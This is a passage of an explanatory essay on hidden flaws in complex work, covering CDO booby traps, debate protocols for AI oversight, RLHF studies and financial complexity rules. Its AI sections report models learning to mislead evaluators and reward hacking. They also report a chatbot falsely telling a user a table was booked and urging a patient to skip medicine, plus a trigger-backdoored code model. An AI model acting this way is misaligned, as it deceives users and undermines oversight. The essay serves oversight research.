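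In the simplest version, a CDO pays a fixed sum unless defaults in its pool exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing. Take a pool of 400 loans. Without lemons, about 200 will default, with a standard deviation of 10 (in general, half the square root of D). If the threshold is 230 defaults, three standard deviations above the average, the model gives these chances of failure:

| Lemon loans in the pool | Expected defaults | Chance that the CDO pays nothing |
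|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 204 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 220 | 13% |
| 60 | 230 | 48% |
| 80 | 240 | 86% |

A pool with eight lemons rarely fails, but one with 80 probably will. If ten pools contain eight lemons each, an average of 0.04 pools fail. If the bank moves all 80 lemons into one pool, the average rises to 0.87. The bank gains because it keeps whatever the loans pay beyond what it owes buyers.

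Arora and colleagues call the overloaded pools a "booby trap" and describe the overload as about one standard deviation, ignoring constant multiples. In the 2009 version of their paper, they compare this to swinging an election. If n people vote at random, a bloc of about √n voters has a good chance of deciding the result. The larger the pool, the smaller the share the bank has to tamper with. If the safety margin is three standard deviations, the bank needs 60 lemons to give a pool of 400 loans an even chance of failing, or 15% of the pool. For a pool of 10,000 loans, it needs 300, or 3%.

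### What the buyer would have to check

A buyer with unlimited computing power would notice the trap without knowing which classes are lemons. If the bank had assigned loans at random, it would be extremely unlikely for any set of classes to turn up together in the same pools as often as the lemons do in a trap. So the buyer could check whether each possible set of classes is overrepresented in some group of pools. But if there are 1,000 classes and 20 of them are lemons, there are more than 10^41 sets to check.

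Faster methods exist. The loans can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for every class and every pool, and a line between a class and a pool whenever the pool contains a loan from that class. A booby trap is a *dense subgraph*, a group of dots with more lines between them than chance would produce. Since trapped pools tend to contain the same lemons, a buyer could look for pairs of pools that have unusually many classes in common. This would catch a crude trap, but the bank can choose the trap's size and density so that this method fails, along with the other fast methods that Arora and colleagues survey.

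Distinguishing such a diagram from a random one is called the hidden dense subgraph problem. Computer scientists believe it is intractable, meaning the time required grows so quickly with the size of the diagram that faster computers would hardly help. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption system based on a similar problem.

### What the trap costs

Arora and colleagues measure the harm as the drop in the total expected payout of all the CDOs when the number of lemons goes from zero to the maximum possible. L is what the lemons would cost buyers if the bank sold its loans without pooling them, N is the number of classes, and M is the number of pools. The examples in the table assume 10,000 classes and 2,500 pools of 400 loans each. The formulas are for very large portfolios and omit constant factors, so only the rough comparison matters.

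| What the bank sells | Loss if the buyer can rule out a trap | Loss if there is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without pooling | L | L |
| CDOs that pay a fixed sum or nothing | L × N/(M√D), or 0.2 L | L × √(N/M), or 2 L |
| Senior tranches | L × N/(MD), or 0.01 L | L × √(N/(MD)), or 0.1 L |

Pooling reduces the loss from lemons, as economists expected, when the buyer can rule out a trap. A buyer who can't rule one out may lose more on CDOs that pay a fixed sum or nothing than the lemons would have cost without pooling, because a failed CDO pays nothing even though many loans in its pool were repaid. Senior tranches are safer because one more default can cost the buyer no more than one loan. Pooling still reduces the loss on senior tranches, but a trap makes that loss about ten times as large as it would be without one.

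Banks also sold CDOs built from other CDOs, and this stacking widens the gap. With suitable thresholds, a stacked CDO that pays either a fixed sum or nothing will almost certainly pay the sum if there is no trap and almost certainly pay nothing if there is one.

Buyers who know that they can't check for traps can avoid being fooled by assuming the worst and paying very little, but this hurts honest banks. Arora and colleagues consider a bank that has an average number of lemons and needs cash, so it values a dollar's worth of loans at only 90 cents. They measure what buyers' suspicion costs this bank as a share of what its loans would be worth without lemons. The cost is about 1% if the bank can sell a single CDO. With many CDOs, it is 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5% if they don't. Selling the loans without pooling would cost 6.2%, and selling nothing would cost 9%.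 These figures depend on illustrative values that Arora and colleagues chose, but they show how suspicion could almost close the market.

In the unravelling argument, suspicion does no harm because honest sellers can prove their goods are sound. Here an honest bank has no such proof, because computer scientists know of no short, general way to prove that a large diagram has no dense subgraph, and they doubt one exists.

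A warranty may not help either. The bank could promise to pay a penalty if anyone found a trap later, once buyers knew which loans had defaulted. But Arora and colleagues describe a version of the model in which default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemons. Half of the good classes then look like lemons even after the defaults are known, and finding the trap still seems to be hard.

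### Did banks do this?

The result shows only that banks could set such traps. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the 2011 article, leaves open whether sellers do. The 2011 article mentions a well-known accusation against Goldman Sachs. The US securities regulator alleged that the bank and an investor who was betting against mortgages worked together to choose especially bad ones for a product called Abacus, whose buyers lost almost $1 billion within months. If this is true, the buyers lacked a fact that more computing power would not have given them, namely how Goldman had selected the mortgages.

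Arora and colleagues say that a test on historical data would be difficult. A trap may be impossible to identify even after buyers have lost money, and there is no public record of each firm's trades in these products.

The result also depends on an unproven assumption, that planted dense subgraphs are hard to find. According to the commentary, this assumption is less standard than the conjecture that P and NP differ, and could turn out to be false. CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, obscures this by calling the buyer's problem NP-complete, a term that describes how difficult the general problem is in its hardest cases. As Barak explained in a comment under the post, the result needs the problem to be hard in typical random cases too, which is a stronger assumption.

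Another commenter objected that real portfolios might be small enough to check, or that an approximate answer might be good enough. Barak agreed that the paper had not studied actual derivatives, but expected real-world complications to make pricing harder, and added that in practice people rely on simulations, which would miss a trap. That may well be true, but a buyer who looked for the trap might still find it. The theory is about what happens as portfolios grow, so it can't settle whether a real portfolio from 2006 was too large to check. Banks also chose loans for diversity rather than at random, so a buyer would have needed a different idea of what an honest portfolio looks like.

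### Products that are hard to tamper with

Ordinary CDOs are vulnerable because their payout depends on the total number of defaults, and a fairly small group of loans can push that total over the threshold. The 2009 version of the paper sketches two alternatives.

One product pays according to whether the number of defaults is odd or even. The bank can determine the outcome of many loans without changing the odds of a payout, as long as enough of the others remain unpredictable. However, buyers could lose their money because one more borrower repaid. A bank that could influence the last loan after seeing the other outcomes would also control the result.

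The other alternative is a tree of majorities. The contract groups the loans in threes, takes the majority outcome in each group, and repeats this with the results until one is left. With 729 loans, this takes six rounds. Ignoring constant factors, the bank would have to control about 64 loans to change the result, compared with about 27 if the contract simply counted defaults. Buyers could then find the trap once they knew which loans had defaulted, so the contract could include a penalty for it. In slides for their talk *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora and colleagues called their tamper-proof design "very preliminary".

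A commenter on the CITP post proposed a simpler approach, letting the buyer decide which loans go together or using a random number generator that both sides can inspect. The bank then can't rig the pools, so the buyer doesn't have to check whether it did. Arora and colleagues also mention using random numbers from a trusted public authority, but point out that banks often have to satisfy other constraints when they build their pools.

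### An argument with an error nobody can find

People who judge long arguments from AI models may face a similar problem. One proposed solution is *debate*, in which two models argue in front of a human judge and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They go through the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

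Debate only works if the critic can find the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested it with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

Factoring is again an example. Suppose the question is whether a very long number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that it is not prime, but the test doesn't identify the factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims must be false. To win, the honest debater has to dispute a false one, but finding it would mean factoring the number. Whichever range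 the honest debater picks, the dishonest one can divide it into ten smaller ranges.

In this example the judge could run the quick test too. Most questions have no such test, so the judge sees only a long argument in which the critic can't point to a mistake, and a correct argument would look the same. If the judge accepts such arguments, dishonest debaters can win with them. But if the judge rejects them whenever the critic insists there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument.

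An earlier design by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoids the problem by making the debater write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was that nobody had to write or read the complete argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer design changes the critic's task. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Bob doesn't have to find the error and only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

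1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob's probability favours Alice's answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other. For instance, Bob can estimate that exactly one of them is false without knowing which.
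4. A random draw from these new probabilities gives a verdict on the main claim, which the rules compare with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction Alice predicted and loses if it is in the other direction. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim.
6. Once the claims are simple enough, a person judges one directly, and the rules compare Bob's last probability with that judgement.

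Suppose that Alice's main claim needs all ten of its smaller claims to be true, that exactly one is false, and that neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each smaller claim 90%. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. Alice then picks a smaller claim and says 90% is too low. She has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing from this either. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to guess which claim was false. With three levels of ten claims each, he would have followed the error to the end only once in 1,000 debates.

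Bob could also try to win by giving false probabilities. To counter this, the rewards grow each round. When Bob's probabilities are checked against the truth, at the latest when a person judges the final claim, an honest Alice gains more than she lost to his earlier false numbers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, if the argument is *stable* (defined below), an honest Alice who knows the answer to every claim in it earns at least a certain amount on average, however much computing power Bob has. Second, for any Alice there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can limit the reward for wrong answers. If Alice is right about only 60% of the questions, this Bob can hold Alice to about 60% of what an honest Alice would earn. The second guarantee holds even if Alice's argument is obfuscated and unstable.

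When a claim has many parts, the limit on Bob's computation can be much higher than "comparable" suggests, because it includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each step. That factor is 512 for three claims but about a billion for ten, so in practice each step would have to involve only a few smaller claims. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing Bob requires the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find a Bob who is good enough.

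### Which arguments are stable?

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't do much damage to its conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug support its use. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of those supportive studies would have to be overturned to change the answer, and ρ is 4. But for a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the proof certainly wrong, if the errors never occur together.

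Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as ρ grows. For an argument three levels deep, the formula gives 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one in 100 million when ρ is 100, which is far too small for training to detect. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish them from unstable arguments that are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to formal proofs, which a computer can check, and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

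An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues still call the use of these ideas in training language models the central empirical question. An early experiment that used this kind of debate to train models on long multiple-choice questions failed, apparently because the training broke some of the theory's assumptions and not just because the models were too small. The theory also assumes that people judge the final, simple claims correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need to work.

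### Hiding a flaw without knowing where it is

The buyer of a CDO and the judge of a debate can both see everything they are evaluating. More disclosure would help them only if it told them where to look, because a flaw that is easy to create may take too much work to find.

The bank, however, knows which loans are lemons, so an investigator might find the trap in its internal memos. A dishonest debater may have no more idea than anyone else where the error is, so questioning it would reveal nothing. Obfuscated arguments also appeared in Barnes and Christiano's tests without anyone designing them in advance. A training process that rewards winning arguments could therefore favour obfuscated ones even if the model has not identified a particular error to hide.

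The proposed remedies both make the producer's work more robust instead of making the overseer better at finding flaws. A tree of majorities makes it harder for a few bad loans to change the payout, and a stable argument is one whose conclusion doesn't depend on a few bad claims. Both remedies also rule out some good work, such as a correct 100-step proof that a single wrong step would have ruined.

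## Does training on human judgement make AI output harder to check?

Researchers can test this with tasks where they know the correct answers but evaluators struggle to judge the model's answers in the time allowed. They train a model to win the evaluators' approval, then check whether approval has risen faster than accuracy. Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind, using a reading task and a programming task.

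### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, and puzzles had an average of 34 tests each.

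Wen and colleagues began with two small open models and taught them to imitate human answers and programs. They then trained the models further, using three different rewards:

- For reading, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments.
- In a separate run on the same task, another reward model predicted the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models.
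- For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written two or three simple tests per program, so this reward stood in for their judgement. It agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

Real people then judged the models' work from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 native English speakers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

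| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

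The evaluators' error rates rose even though they used their full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The increase was widespread, affecting 71% and 76% of the readers under the two rewards and 90% of the programmers. But there were only ten programmers, and the increase in their error rates barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

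### More convincing arguments, less readable programs

The original reading model's errors were often easy to spot because its argument might switch from one answer to the other or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, it defended one answer throughout and supported it with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Selection produced this illegible work, but the arguments misled people by being coherent, and Wen and colleagues don't report that they became more complicated.

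The programming result bears more directly on complexity. The trained model's faulty programs had more branches and fewer helper functions, the named pieces of code that each do one job. In one example, the original program passed 58.3% of the tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. Evaluators could find the original's fault because it was inside a clearly separated function. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they relied on tests they wrote themselves, and it passed all of them.

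The training reward depended only on two tests, so a tangled program earned exactly as much as a tidy one that passed the same tests, and nothing extra for fooling people. Selection explains why faults that simple tests miss became more common. The loss of readability looks more like the one in the mathematics training described earlier, where clarity earned nothing. Both changes made the evaluators' job harder, but the experiment doesn't separate their contributions to the 18-point rise in false acceptance.

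In a further run, Wen and colleagues only rewarded programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, false acceptance rose much less, and the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The harm therefore came mainly from the incomplete reward. In the reading task, a model rewarded only for correct answers wrote unconvincing arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

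Wen and colleagues found little sign that the programming model was hiding faults on purpose. They tested it with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but did little better than guessing on the programming model. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't hiding faults on purpose, since a detector can also fail for other reasons.

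### A judge that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result may come from errors in the experiment. They had planned to build on the work, but became suspicious when their copy of the reading model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

The code showed that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could judge only how plausible the argument sounded. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. In most cases, therefore, the model being trained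 could only guess, and it could raise its score only by arguing for its guess more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts, such as by asking the model to reason before it answered. They were looking for *reward hacking*, which they defined as a rising score with falling accuracy.

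| Set-up | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% | Yes |
| Full stories, newer model, new prompts | 49% | 72% | No |
| Shortened stories, newer model, new prompts | not given | close to 50% | No |

The second row reverses the original finding, since the model earned a higher score by getting more answers right. The last row is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but the reward hacking did not return when the information was missing again. They didn't test the newer model and the new prompts separately, but one or both must have been enough to prevent it. The missing stories do clearly explain why the model failed to learn the task.

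Their definition of reward hacking also leaves out a model that stays at 50% accuracy while its arguments become more persuasive, though such a model would still mislead people. The rerun had no human evaluators, so it can't rule out this case.

Chandna and colleagues examined the programming task only lightly and did not retrain the model. They found that the experiment had cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could itself encourage dense code. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

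Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the supervision flawed on purpose, to test whether a model trained by a flawed judge would also fool real people. They had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that a judge without the story is realistic because a busy person can't read a long article to verify every answer. They also said that many developers shorten texts because they lack the computing power to train on long ones.

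This defends the judge better than it defends the model's training. Many overseers do judge work without reading everything behind it. But a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would be unlikely to withhold most of the story from it. Chandna and colleagues note that the original paper mentions neither choice.

### What is left of the result

The human results are still valid measurements. People approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. But the re-analysis weakens the claim that this would happen under ordinary RLHF with a capable model and a sensible set-up.

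The two sets of results are also more consistent than they first appear. In the worked example earlier, a style that hides flaws helped the producer most when the producer often failed. A reading model without the story is an extreme case, because it is right only half the time and can improve only by sounding better. With the story, it could win more approval by being right. This suggests that training on approval is most likely to produce misleading work on tasks that the model can't yet do. More capable models would have fewer such tasks, but the remaining ones would probably be those that people find hardest to check. Neither group varied task difficulty to test this.

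The evidence about complexity is weaker. It comes only from the programming task, which had ten evaluators and a length limit that might explain some of the tangled code. Training also used a reward based on simple tests in place of human judgement, so no human preference for complicated code, real or predicted, influenced the results.

### When users give the ratings

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on feedback can reward deception. Carroll also co-led *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studied feedback from users, who may be easier to mislead than paid evaluators. The researchers trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In each round, they used the best-rated conversations as examples of what to do more often and the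 worst-rated ones as examples of what to do less often, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

The chatbot reliably learned harmful ways to please users. In one setting, a user asked it to book a restaurant table, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot told the user it had made the reservation. In another, a transplant patient wanted to hear that skipping a dose of essential medicine was fine, so the chatbot encouraged the patient to skip it.

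Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward such behaviour, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who sampled a few hundred conversations could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative chatbots no worse than the original. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, the chatbots did better on safety tests but remained almost as harmful. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

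Most of this results from selection during training. Williams and colleagues also gave the chatbots a private space for reasoning, where they mostly wrote text that justified whatever training had rewarded. Some of the text was consistent with deliberate strategy. This is the closest any study discussed here comes to showing a model hiding a flaw on purpose.

The false claim "Your table is booked" was easy to understand, and it deceived the user only because they couldn't see the error message. Because the study used simulated users, it can't show how many real people would reward such answers. It does show that if a small share of raters have a weakness, training can teach a model to find and exploit it.

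Vague language can mislead evaluators too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of its answers that received the highest possible rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace advice, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and true but misleading statements. This again suggests that training selected for such answers, which are hard to check because they commit to so little.

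### Long answers and technical words

If evaluators prefer long or technical answers regardless of content, training will produce more of them. People's preference for length seems small; *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer answers were only slightly more likely to win a comparison. A model acting as evaluator may prefer length more strongly. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with human judges about 419 pairs of answers, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose the longer answer when people preferred the shorter one.

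Long answers may contain more useful information, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having a model rewrite answers to change one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In their example of jargon, a plain remark that exercise helps with blood pressure and weight became a sentence about "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization."

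Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human and reward-model judgements on pairs of answers, one of which had been altered to have more of a feature such as jargon or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same kind of pairs. The reward models usually scored the altered answer higher, while people on average slightly disliked it. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores conflicted with the human majority more than half the time.

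The human choices used to train the reward models may partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Better answers may have happened to use more technical terms, and a reward model that learned this weak pattern could favour jargon even where it added nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which the altered answer lost, but the reward models' disagreement with people across all five features fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

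Training a model against such a reward model would select for unnecessary jargon, although Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train one to test this. The jargon would make the output more complex, but developers would probably notice it more easily than the misleading arguments in the reading experiment, because people tend to dislike jargon.

### Checking code that AI wrote

Programmers increasingly review code they did not write. A model can reduce this work by writing *assertions*, short statements of what must be true of a program's result, which people can check instead of the whole program. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 programmers short functions with correct and incorrect assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

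The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and experience made no clear difference. For one function, 92% recognised the correct assertion and only 10% noticed that the other was wrong. People who accepted a wrong assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the mistake took 123.

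Explanations did not help. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers judged less accurately than with an exact explanation, and were more confident than with no explanation. An overseer who asks for an explanation of the work may therefore feel more certain without getting better at finding faults.

These results count against the idea that people miss flaws mainly because work is complicated. The wrong assertions had slightly more branching, but this did not account for the difference in accuracy. But Kaufman and Murali had excluded very long assertions, so they compared only short ones. Their experiment shows a high rate of false acceptance, which a selection process could exploit, though it doesn't show any of the three routes to illegible work because it did not compare models before and after training.

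In real projects, code seems to become more complicated when AI agents start contributing. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. Its complexity measure was based on how hard a program's logic is to follow, adjusted for the amount of code. After adoption, complexity rose by about 35% in projects that were new to AI tools and by about 43% in those that had already used AI assistants. In the second group, however, complexity was already unusually high two months before adoption, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

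*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) suggests that the tasks did not require all of this complexity. It uses the same kind of data to compare projects with and without written instructions for their agents, such as coding standards. Among projects new to AI tools, complexity rose by 53% without such instructions and by 27% with them. If the instructions caused the difference, about half of the increase was unnecessary. But teams that write instructions may also be more careful in other ways, and the paper presents the result only as a hypothesis to test.

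Neither study of open-source projects shows why the agents write this way. Possible causes include training on human approval, training that rewards code for passing tests, and the speed at which agents add features.

Code can also be hard to check because the person responsible for it didn't write it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write some code themselves and generate some by prompting a model. On average, they solved comprehension tasks 20% faster with their own code and found 11% more of the faults planted in it. People who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood the code least. Some of this gap would presumably remain even if the model wrote perfectly tidy code, because people learn how a program works by writing it.

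None of these studies included an equivalent of Beckett's price experiment for AI-written code, in which researchers would vary only how complicated the code is and count how often reviewers approve faulty versions.

### Reasoning text that nobody grades

Developers often train models to reason before answering by rewarding only correct final answers. The same method made the mathematics model's work illegible. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards are not enough to produce reasoning that leads a separate checker to the same answer.

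Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured legibility by whether a model's reasoning helps a weaker model. They took about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, gave progressively longer portions of each to two much weaker models, and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th on this measure.

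Roytburg and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and legibility, but there are large exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in legibility, and DeepSeek-R1 was close behind it on both. Across the 12 models, the two rankings correlate at only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Longer reasoning also tended to help the weaker models more, probably because it skipped fewer steps, so requiring only brevity could make reasoning harder to check. Because the study compares finished models, it can't show how training on correctness changed any one of them.

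The legibility measure seems to matter for oversight, at least in mathematics. Weak models were better at telling right from wrong mathematical reasoning when it came from a model that scored well for legibility. This didn't hold for graduate-level science questions, which the weak models may have known too little to judge. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test human readers.

Some reasoning text is so strange that no measure is needed to show it is hard to read. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagree about why OpenAI's o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." Some argue that a model's language will drift from ordinary English unless something in training keeps it there. Others reply that most models from other companies remain fairly readable, including some more capable ones, so o3's style may have come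 from a poor starting point or a faulty training process.

The comparison between companies is weak evidence, because those with readable models may have trained the reasoning text directly, on purpose or by accident. A participant with access to early o3 transcripts said the endless repetition appeared mostly after safety training, though the text had already drifted from normal usage in less extreme ways. If so, training on correctness alone can't explain the worst examples.

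Adding a reward for predicted human preferences would not necessarily make reasoning clearer either. Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with three existing reward models. When they compared only problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, the scores had almost no relationship with how much the reasoning helped a weaker model.

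## Have rules that demand simplicity worked in finance?

Financial regulators have tried several ways to protect people from products they can't understand. Some rules limit how complex a product may be. Others require plain wording or a standard summary, or make the seller check that customers understand what they are buying. A cap on fees protects buyers whether or not they understand the product.

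### Three mechanisms in France

Since 2010, the French markets regulator, the AMF, has judged structured products partly by counting the mechanisms in their payoff formulas. Under its policy *La commercialisation des instruments financiers complexes* (2010), a product fails if it guarantees less than 90% of the buyer's capital and its formula has more than three mechanisms. A cap, averaging, and a guarantee that disappears below some threshold each count as one mechanism. A well-known share index adds nothing to the count, an index with a decrement adds one, and a more elaborate custom index adds two.

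Products that fail are still legal, but their advertising must state prominently that the AMF considers them too complex for non-professional investors. According to AMAFI, the trade association for French financial markets, no distributor will risk selling a product widely with that warning, so in practice the warning works like a ban on public sale.

The regulator later evaluated its own rule by studying 6,217 products sold in France between 2001 and 2018 (AMF, 2020). It found that the number of mechanisms fell markedly after 2010. Célérier and Vallée had found complexity rising across Europe until then, so the rule probably contributed to the fall. But the number of scenarios in the formulas rose, which partly offset the improvement. For example, a clause that ends a product early can apply on one date or on eight. If a rule counts the clause once either way, a bank can add dates without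 using more of its allowance.

Banks also changed the indices they used after the AMF tightened its treatment of complex ones in 2016. They used both the most complex indices and the simpler ones less, and turned to newly created indices. The most complex products performed worst, as Célérier and Vallée would have expected. But the AMF measured returns before costs, so we can't tell from its study whether simpler formulas came with lower markups.

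Many products are also unaffected by the limit. Jayanne 4 guaranteed all of the saver's capital, so it could have had any number of mechanisms. Fixeo put capital at risk, but its three features would have kept it just within the limit if the AMF had counted them as Célérier and Vallée did. Sellers don't have to print the warning on private placements, which they may offer to at most 149 ordinary investors in a country. AMF-ACPR found that these products are generally riskier and more complex than those on public sale. It also found that, outside life insurance, banks issue far more private placements than public products, though each has few buyers.

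A limit on complexity doesn't limit risk either. In December 2025 the AMF added an exception that lets securities tied to Bitcoin and other large crypto-assets pass its test for underlying assets if they use no leverage and meet several other conditions. A security that follows the price of Bitcoin is easy to describe, but it could still lose most of its value.

### A stricter count in Belgium, and a ban in Norway

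Belgium's regulator, the FSMA, asked distributors in 2011 to stop selling particularly complex products to individual investors. Its *Moratorium on the distribution of particularly complex structured products* calls this a voluntary first step that will last until new rules replace it. Almost all providers joined, according to the trade outlet Structured Retail Products. The original criteria also allowed up to three mechanisms, but they covered products with guaranteed capital too.

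The Belgian count is meant to separate features that help the buyer from the rest. Under FSMA's *Technical questions relating to the provisions of the moratorium* (2011), a guaranteed minimum payment doesn't count as a mechanism, and neither does averaging at the end if it covers no more than a third of the product's life. If an index rises steadily, averaging over the last third reduces the gain by only about a sixth. Jayanne 4 averaged over all eight years, so its averaging would have counted.

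Belgium also rejects formulas in which a tiny change in the index moves the payout by more than 10% of the sum invested. Fixeo would have failed this test, because a fall just past its 40% limit cost savers about 40% of their money. The FSMA rules out products that may end early and leave capital unprotected, because the saver's possible loss is larger than the possible gain. In France, AMF-ACPR found that the great majority of products can end early and that they generally put capital at risk. Belgium therefore rules out the most common French design, even though both countries have the same limit of three mechanisms.

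Distributors kept proposing products that failed the FSMA's review. According to SRP's reports, the FSMA blocked 46 products in 2014. Of the products with new features that it examined, it blocked 16 of 39 in 2018, 12 of 38 in 2020 and 5 of 16 in 2022. All those blocked in 2022 used the banks' own indices, as did many of those blocked in 2020. The complexity had moved from the formula to the index, much as it had in France. In 2023 the FSMA blocked none. Distributors may have learned the rules by then, but higher interest rates had also made simple guaranteed products easier to offer.

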